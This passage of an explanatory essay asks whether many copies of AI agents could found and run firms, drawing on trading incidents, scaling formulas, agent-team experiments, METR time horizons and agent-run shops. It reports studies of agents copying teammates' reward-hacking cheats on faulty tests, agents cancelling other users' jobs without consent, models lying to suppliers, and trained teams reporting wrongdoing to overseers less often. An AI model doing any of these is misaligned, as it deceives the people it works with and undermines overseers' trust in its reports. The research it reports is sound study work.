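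In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made some four million trades in the shares of 154 companies. The firm lost more than $460 million, or around $10 million a minute. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to malfunction too. Knight survived only because outside investors put in $400 million within days, and a rival acquired it the next year.

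The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 involved many firms. According to the joint report of the SEC and the US futures regulator, it began when a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to account for 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

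The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it in a few minutes, before recovering most of the loss. As market makers withdrew, some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with adding to the selling pressure by placing large sell orders he never meant to carry out. He later pleaded guilty, though economists disagree about how much his orders contributed.

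The fall in futures stopped after the Chicago exchange's computers halted trading for five seconds. That is a long time for a trading program, and it was enough for buyers to return. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from those before the crash.

### Slowing the machines down

The halt in Chicago was triggered by a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops trading after a large price move. Within weeks of the crash, American exchanges began to use similar halts for individual shares. Separate circuit breakers cover the whole US stock market. They stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

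Pre-trade risk checks can block an order before it reaches the exchange. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to have automatic limits on the orders they send, so that a faulty program cannot commit more money than the firm can afford. Knight was subject to this rule when its system failed. The SEC found Knight's controls inadequate and fined the firm $12 million.

Unlike those two measures, a speed bump can make it less profitable to be a few microseconds ahead, by delaying certain messages. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. This gives the exchange time to update some of the prices on its books before a fast firm can take advantage of stale ones.

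Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough change: frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. A lead of five microseconds would help only if the news arrived in the last five microseconds, or one 20,000th, of the period. If several firms saw a stale offer, they would have to outbid each other, so most of the gain would go to the seller. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also argued that batching would make small flash crashes less likely, partly because continuous trading, unlike batching, is designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

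Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would lower investors' trading costs, measured by the spread they pay, by 17 per cent. Yet most large exchanges still process orders one at a time during the day. Regulators have not agreed on what to do, and the firms that profit from the races have good reason to defend the present rules. A market's operator can remove a speed advantage by changing a few lines of its rulebook, but someone has to persuade the operator to do it.

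### Language models trading with real money

Language models are too slow for the races, but they might earn money by choosing better trades. Nof1, an AI research company, tested this in a public contest called Alpha Arena in October and November 2025. It gave six leading models $10,000 each and let them trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. The models received the same price data and instructions, and each chose on its own what to buy or sell, how much to risk and how much to borrow.

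Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished first with a gain of about 22 per cent, and DeepSeek's model gained about 5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 31 per cent, Grok 4 about 45 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 57 per cent and GPT-5 about 63 per cent. Together, the six lost more than a quarter of their money. Nof1 reported that in its earlier trial runs, the models had traded so often that fees cancelled out their small gains.

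A contest this short is very weak evidence of skill. Bitcoin commonly moves by about 2 per cent in a day. With borrowing that multiplies each move by ten, a trader who guesses at random can easily gain or lose most of the stake in 17 days. The final ranking could therefore be mostly luck. Still, the heavy losses suggest that several models took risks a careful trader would have avoided.

Nof1 held another round later that year with American shares and four sets of rules. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 came first, with an average gain of about 12 per cent, and was the only one of eight models to make a profit overall. The round lasted only about two weeks, so it had the same weakness.

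Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may well trade better. But if a publicly available model reliably spots underpriced shares, many investors will use it and prices will adjust. An owner who keeps a better model private could profit for longer, until their own trades begin to move prices against them.

### Where other plans resemble a market

Trading suits fast software for reasons that seldom apply elsewhere. A company's shares are interchangeable, so a seller doesn't need to know or trust the buyer. The contract is standard, and the exchange guarantees an immediate response. A program also learns within seconds whether a trade made money, and can improve over millions of attempts. A lobbyist, by contrast, may wait years for a vote and never find out whether the law would have passed without the lobbying.

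Some other activities share a few of these features. Advertisers' computers already bid for space on a web page while it loads, and resellers use programs to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. A first-come, first-served government subsidy would also reward speed. In each case, the amount on offer limits what the fastest participants can gain, and the organiser can change the rules if they take too much.

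Much ordinary business already works more like a batch auction. When a city wants a new bridge, it sets a deadline and compares the bids afterwards, so a bid that arrives three weeks early has no advantage over one that arrives an hour before the deadline. Many employers, grant-makers and investors choose similarly. An agent that can write a bid in ten minutes gains nothing by submitting it first, but it can spend the remaining weeks improving that bid or preparing hundreds of others.

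## Many copies: diminishing returns and coordination costs

An agent that prepares hundreds of bids at once benefits from running many copies as well as from its speed. But output rarely grows in proportion to the number of workers, whether they are people or programs, so the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's estimate would probably produce much less than 300 million times what one copy can.

### Duplicated effort

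Two researchers who have never heard of each other may run the same experiment. Economists who study research allow for this loss by writing the useful output of *L* people working at the same time as

useful output = *L*^*λ*.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) is 1 if nobody repeats anyone else's work, and it falls as their work overlaps more. At *λ* = 0.5, doubling the workforce raises output by only 41 per cent. A million copies then produce as much as a thousand would without overlap, and Karnofsky's 300 million as much as about 17,000.

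Economists have not agreed on a value of *λ* even for human researchers. Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that estimates from patent studies ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, while models of economic growth often use about 0.75. A million workers would count as about 4 if *λ* were 0.1, 4,000 if it were 0.6 and 32,000 if it were 0.75. These figures describe research, where usually only the first person to make a discovery adds much. A million copies that each translate a different letter hardly duplicate each other's work, so their *λ* is close to 1.

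The value of extra copies can also change during a project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in early 2026 without a manager. Each copy claimed a task by writing a short text file that the others could see, did the work, and merged it into the shared code. At first the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, so each copy could pick a different one.

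Then the copies tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which is a single enormous program. Every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 copies achieved about as much as one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. Each copy could then look for different bugs in different files.

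The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers, judged the result a competent textbook implementation of the kind a strong undergraduate team might write.

Copies can also get in each other's way by making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents, each of which chose which service to send its request to. In some groups all nine agents received the same number along with their instructions, and in others each received a different one. For two of the models, the agents picked each service about as often in one condition as in the other, but the groups with different numbers wasted less capacity because their members spread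 out. Human staff already differ in background and habits, but someone who runs copies may have to add variety on purpose.

### Communication

A team of *n* workers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Ten workers make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a million make about 500 billion. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, used this arithmetic in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. It helps explain Brooks's law, the rule that adding staff to a late software project makes it later. Training the newcomers also takes up existing staff's time.

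No large organisation lets everybody talk to everybody. If workers communicate only with their own manager and subordinates, a million workers need just under a million links. But if each manager has ten subordinates, the hierarchy is about six levels deep, and a message between two people at the bottom may pass through eleven others, each of whom may shorten or misunderstand it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of communication in small teams of AI agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Each team had at most four agents and roughly the same total computing budget as a single agent. When agents worked separately and one program combined their answers, the overhead was 58 per cent compared with a single agent. It was 285 per cent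 when the agents had a manager, and 515 per cent when they had a manager and could also contact each other directly.

Averaged over all the tasks, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, because there was less left to gain and the overhead remained. The models in this experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. The experiment also used a fixed budget, whereas an owner with idle chips can let a team use far more computing than one agent could.

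Larger teams have since produced much more impressive results. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of around 10,000 agents settled a famous question about the equations of fluid motion by proving that a smooth flow can break down, reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and a model then took another 17 hours to put it into a form a computer could check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

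These agents spent little of their effort communicating. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so there was only one message for about every 18 pairs. OpenAI divided the agents into groups that could communicate only internally, and gave separate groups different versions of the problem. Its staff encouraged the agents to try different approaches. Later, the staff had Codex, the company's coding agent, collect the most useful ideas from each group, which they used to guide the other groups. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

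The run shows that 10,000 copies can contribute to a single result, but not how much each added, because nobody gave the same problem to 1,000 agents for comparison. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Because of that solution, the staff moved agents over from other problems, so the larger group started with a strong hint.

### Contention and consistency

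Workers also slow each other down without exchanging a word. They may queue for a machine that only one can use at a time, or continue from a plan that a colleague has just changed. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, proposed a formula that covers both problems:

*C*(*N*) = *N* / (1 + *α*(*N* − 1) + *βN*(*N* − 1)).

Here *C*(*N*) is the output of *N* workers as a multiple of what one produces. *α* (alpha) measures contention, the time workers lose queuing for shared resources. *β* (beta) measures the effort of keeping everyone's information consistent. If *β* is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law and output levels off at 1/*α*. If *β* is positive, output peaks and then falls, because the number of pairs to keep consistent grows faster than the number of workers.

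Suppose *α* = 0.02 and *β* = 0.0001. Output then peaks at about 99 workers, who together produce 25 times as much as one. A thousand workers would produce only eight times as much as one. The first 50 workers produce 22 times as much as one, and the next 49 add less than three times one worker's output. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends judging a larger design by what the extra agent adds.

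Several experiments have found a similar pattern, in which results improve as agents are added and then worsen. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams built from a small older model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered 61 per cent of a set of algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight. The researchers kept the length of text each agent had to read constant, and concluded that coordination rather than overlong text caused the decline. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use instead of accuracy in teams that built web applications. Those teams used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents.

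Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes what the company's models can do, had larger groups of agents develop computer games for 12 hours. As group size rose from 10 agents to 80, a smaller share of the code changes that agents proposed made it into the shared program, and for some models the share fell steeply. The larger groups did not necessarily get less done in total. If 80 agents propose eight times as many changes as 10, the number accepted still rises unless the share falls to an eighth of what it was or lower. But the games were bad at every group size, with confusing controls, and instructions that assigned roles or put one agent in charge made little difference.

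An owner can avoid much of this loss by keeping teams small. With the same *α* and *β*, a team of 10 does the work of 8.4 separate workers, so 100,000 such teams would do the work of about 840,000. A single team of a million would produce almost nothing, because its members would spend nearly all their time keeping up with each other. The calculation assumes the small teams never need the same resource or have to agree on anything, so it applies to 100,000 unrelated projects, not one enormous project.

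### Correlated errors

Asking many people to check a plan helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Copies of one model have had the same training, so if one copy misreads a tax rule, the others may well misread it too. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging *n* such judgements is then only as accurate as averaging

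*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*. With *ρ* = 0.1, ten copies are worth 5.3 independent judgements, a hundred are worth 9.2, and no number of copies is ever worth more than 10. With *ρ* = 0.5, the limit is 2.

| Copies | Pairs | Useful output at *λ* = 0.5 | Output by Gunther's formula | Independent judgements at *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
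| 100 | 4,950 | 10 | 25 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 32 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

Each column isolates one mechanism, using illustrative parameters. The last column matters for forecasts and for checking work, but not for tasks such as packing boxes, where a thousand workers with the same habits still pack a thousand times as much as one.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a way to estimate the limit on what a real team gains from extra agents. The effect is named after a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. A small trial run yields two numbers, and the team's owner can use one of them to tell whether extra agents will keep adding independent evidence or soon reach a fixed limit. The owner can then test whether mixing different models or reducing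 contact between agents raises that limit.

Copies that see each other's work can pick up each other's faults. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs, and one test for each program was faulty, so only cheating code could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating. Among agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent of those working alone cheated anyway. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated too.

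Catching the cheat did not undo its effect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent.

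On a second problem in the same networks, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any of the experiments, and it reported the faulty test every time it saw that another agent's cheat had been accepted. But for models that do copy each other, the correlation *ρ* rises as the copies work together, so training alone does not determine it. The shared record that saves them from repeating work can also spread bad habits.

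### What copies have that staff lack

Except for the count of pairs, these formulas compare a group with the same number of separate workers, each producing as much as one would alone. Human organisations suffer these losses too. Walmart employs about two million people, and nobody thinks it produces two million times what one shop assistant could. So in a contest between an AI workforce and a human one, the important question is which loses less.

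A company may need months to recruit and train a good engineer, but a new copy of a model starts in seconds with all of the model's knowledge, so the part of Brooks's law about training newcomers almost disappears. An owner can also stop a copy as soon as it has no work, without paying severance or damaging morale.

An AI copy can hand over a complete record of what it did, whereas a departing employee leaves some notes and takes the rest of what they know with them. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), for instance, every agent could read any teammate's full working record. Handover still takes effort, because a model can attend to only so much text at once. Carlini's copies began each session with no memory of earlier ones and spent a lot of time orienting themselves, so he had them keep detailed notes for their successors.

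*Avalon-M1* also suggests that models can learn to work in teams. It trained one model to act as both a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and gave all the agents the same reward for the team's result. A team of nine scored 39 per cent on a test of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 24 per cent for a single agent. The team did better than a single agent on 12 of 16 tests, though not on programming. Two other models without this training did worse in the same set-up than they did alone on 12 of the 16 tests.

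Most of the improvement came from doing more work. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent write as many tokens as the whole team, it recovered about four fifths of the gain but took about three times as long, so the main benefit of using a team was speed. The teams also changed how they organised themselves during training. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as team leaders rose from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent, and more teams reviewed each other's work.

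### Firms without the usual limits on size

Economists have long asked why one enormous firm does not do everything, given how much a monopolist could earn. Ronald Coase answered in 1937 that coordination becomes harder as a firm grows, until buying something from outside costs less than organising it inside. Later economists have refined his answer.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that many of these difficulties come from human nature. People can pass on only a fraction of what they know, and most dislike work, so firms pay for supervision. Agents exchange information almost instantly, and their designers may be able to remove any tendency to shirk. A firm can also use the data its agents produce as they work to improve all its copies at once.

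Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs change the economy suddenly rather than gradually, from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. This matters for the ordinary-plan claim because it would weaken one of the oldest limits on any single company's growth. They add that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

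Coase's reasoning can also lead to the opposite result. Agents could make it cheaper to find a supplier, negotiate a contract and check the delivery, which would favour buying from outside and keep firms small. Whether firms grow depends on whether the cost of coordinating work internally falls faster than the cost of buying from outside. So far the argument for giant firms rests mostly on theory, and experiments with agent teams show that coordinating copies still adds a lot of overhead.

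### Whether copies want the same thing

A company spends a lot of effort aligning its employees' careers and interests with its aims. Copies of one model have no rival careers, but identical training doesn't guarantee that their goals are compatible. Two copies can cooperate if both are trying to prevent a war, but they are in conflict if each is trying to get the last hotel room for its own user.

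In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when agents with different users share something scarce. In one of their four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving all the researchers achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the agents achieved 30 per cent if they could message each other and 7 per cent if they could not.

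Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything was 66 per cent in teams of 4 and 10 per cent in teams of 16. By contrast, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, though this usually improved the overall result. Opus 5 agents never did this.

These teams did better when one agent had authority or the agents had clear rules. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, and the teams for 4 and 8 users then did better than the single agent. In another environment, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent acting for all the patients.

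Copies working for a single ambitious principal would not have to serve competing users. But even a team with one client can neglect what no member is responsible for. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance.

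A single agent usually gave more weight to catching cases, while a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, gave more weight to cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so the gap on one task does not reliably predict the gap on another.

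Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, with each programmer looking after its own part. The teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, and less likely to repair it when they saw that it would harm patients. Differences in testing, noticing harm and repairing the program statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. A group chat and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any part of it.

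So agents that share training and a client avoid many conflicts of interest, but they still need management. A principal who wants the organisation to stay within the law, or to stop spending at a certain point, would have to make some agent responsible for that. The principal would also have to hear about problems. Throughout training, the agents in *Avalon-M1* almost always refused harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report wrongdoing to their human overseers as training progressed. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded such reports.

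### Which work divides well

How well a team of agents performs can depend on the task. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams with a manager scored 81 per cent higher than single agents on financial analysis. One agent could read regulatory filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and the manager combined their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. A single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft. A team used one agent to find the recipe, which took no time, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

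Searching for information is also easy to divide among agents. In Anthropic's 2025 research assistant, a lead agent sent others to research separate parts of a question. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* reports that this system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent in Anthropic's own tests. The number of tokens used accounted for 80 per cent of the differences in performance, so the extra agents helped largely by allowing more reading in the same time. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so it makes sense only for questions whose answers are worth the cost.

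Much of the work in an ordinary plan is of this kind. Copies can look for suppliers in a thousand towns, write to 100,000 possible customers or maintain separate pieces of software, and they rarely need to consult each other. They do need a shared list so that two copies don't write to the same customer, but a computer can easily keep one.

A single strategy is hard to divide among copies of an agent because each decision depends on the others. If one copy decides to enter the German market while another commits the same money to a factory in Texas, someone has to choose between them, and adding copies won't improve that choice proportionally. More copies can examine the options beforehand, but they may all make the same mistake.

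Relationships are even harder to divide among copies. A bank manager considering a large loan wants to deal with one borrower who remembers last month's promises. Many copies can prepare for the meeting, and any one of them might attend, because they can share a complete record. But there is only one conversation to have, and sending ten copies would probably lose the loan. An owner with a million copies therefore gets the most from them by finding many separate people to deal with and projects to run, and may not find enough good projects for all of them.

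## Founding and running firms over months

An owner with thousands of copies of an AI agent could start thousands of firms. But a firm rarely pays off quickly, so someone has to run it competently for months or years. AI agents have an advantage over people because they don't get bored or leave for a better job. However, they make mistakes, and a plan to run a firm can have thousands of steps, any of which they could get wrong.

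### How mistakes add up

The risk from an agent's own mistakes compounds with each step, as it does with the thousand obstacles in the toy model of a would-be ruler. If the agent gets each step right with probability *r* and a single mistake ruins the plan, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *r*^*n*. At 99.9 per cent reliability per step, the chance of success is 37 per cent for 1,000 steps and about one in 400 for 6,000.

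Workers of any kind notice some of their mistakes and put them right. If *c* is the share of mistakes that the agent repairs before they do harm, the chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*))^*n*.

| Share of mistakes repaired (*r* = 99.9%) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

An agent gains exactly as much from repairing nine in ten of its mistakes as from making a tenth as many. If it doesn't repair them, working day and night only makes it reach a fatal mistake sooner.

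Most businesses can survive more mistakes than this formula allows. A shop that orders too many candles loses some money and carries on, though it closes if it runs out of cash. The rate of mistakes that the business can't recover from therefore matters most.

Limited memory makes it harder for an agent to recover from mistakes. Over a year, an agent that runs a business produces far more text than its model can process at once, so it has to rely on notes. If it writes down a wrong price, every later order may repeat the error. An agent can also drift from its instructions a little at a time. For example, a discount for one customer might become a precedent for the next, until the shop sells most things below cost.

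Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, founders of the San Francisco company Andon Labs, studied such failures in early 2025 by having agents run a simulated vending machine. The agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and then rarely recovered. The failures did not cluster around the point when an agent's memory filled up, so a bigger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

### How long a task models can finish

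METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore rates each model by its time horizon. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. METR times experts on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

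chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the time horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many copies of an agent could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what came before can understand. Running a firm often depends on knowledge of earlier work in the same way.

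METR's results also suggest that trying again helps a persistent agent with some tasks, but that for others it lacks an ability that more attempts will not supply. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures had all been random slips, as in the reliability formula, nearly every task would have had mixed results.

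METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year in about 20 months.

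The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks took human experts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

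Most of METR's tasks involve software, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. Founders work with vaguer goals and wait longer to find out whether they were right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks from its own daily work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

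AI agents' horizons on office work may be far shorter than those estimated from tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80 per cent success estimated from test scores with those OpenAI and Google had measured on work inside the companies. The test-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At a 33-fold gap, a 40-hour horizon estimated from tests would be about 73 minutes on office work.

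### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' current version of the simulation by Petersson and Backlund, gives an agent $500 to run one vending machine for a simulated year and scores it by the money it has in the bank at the end. The agent looks for suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the price, season, weather and day of the week. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

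Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of about $5,500. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 in early 2026, and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515.

Andon Labs lists the $11,182, an average of five runs, on the leaderboard for agents that run a machine alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) instead attributed it to a year of competition against other agents. In the competitive version, called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished a July round of Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

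Competition lowered every score when the same three models took both the solo test and the Arena in September. Andon Labs (2026) reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* that GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in the Arena, a drop of 27 per cent. Grok 4.7 earned 25 per cent less in the Arena and Claude Opus 5.5 earned 12 per cent less, although each model had only two rivals there. Andon Labs also found that all three models lied to suppliers, so some of the profit came from conduct that could drive away a real firm's suppliers.

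Even without competition, the agents earn much less than they could. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's result. Because this is an estimate rather than a person's actual score, the true gap may be smaller. The best score has been rising almost linearly, by about $822 a month. At that rate, the best model would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, much slower progress than METR's doublings suggest.

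The highest-scoring agents work steadily all year and get good prices by bargaining or finding better suppliers. Some newer models do worse. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It had also recognised the test and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were tricks.

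Running the agents costs little compared with what they earn. A simulated year cost $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. After fees and the initial $500, Sol would have made about $13,800. That would be a poor income for a person working full time on one machine, but an owner could run another copy of the agent for each additional machine.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs began testing agents in a real shop in spring 2025. In *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the products and prices, and could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office chat system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

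The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of drinks that cost $15. Customers also talked it into discounts. It once agreed to stop giving discounts to employees, who were nearly all its customers, but resumed them within days.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the business, which expanded to New York and London. The agent got better records of customers and costs, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared. Anthropic credited the required checks with much of the improvement, while a second agent acting as chief executive helped little.

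The improvement did not hold in a separate trial at the Wall Street Journal, where one agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Andon Labs opened a bigger project, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Petersson and Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the stock and hired two full-time employees for the shop. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

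Luna struggled to plan the employees' shifts and kept ordering candles. The founders told Good Morning America that it had spent around $15,000 on stock and made only about $2,000 in sales. Those were early figures, but the costs are high for any shopkeeper. Rent for three years totals $270,000, so the starting money would cover just over 13 months of rent and nothing else. If goods cost half their selling price, Luna has to sell $15,000 worth a month to pay the rent, before wages. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely.

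Some of the obstacles would be familiar to any new shop owner. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote a post, *On Running a Real Business*, complaining of suppliers who stopped replying and software that didn't work. It admitted that many visitors came only once, out of curiosity about the AI. To bring them back, it had started a book club and agreed to sell local artists' work on consignment, meaning the shop pays the artist only after a sale.

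Andon Labs also has an agent running a café in Stockholm. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Other agents handle purchasing, deliveries and customer messages, while people still make the coffee.

A plan to build many firms could easily fail at hiring, but agents have now hired people in both San Francisco and Stockholm. However, both agents had a company behind them that could sign a lease and act as the legal employer. Their shops also attracted press coverage and curious visitors, which the hundredth such shop would not.

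### Firms that agents invent themselves

Selling snacks in an office is easier than starting a company, because the customers are already there. In July 2026 the research company Bottleneck Labs gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the leading models, a phone app with 61 users, $350 and 24 hours to make the app grow. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent improved the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and earned no revenue. Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447, of which about $100 came out of the agent's accounts.

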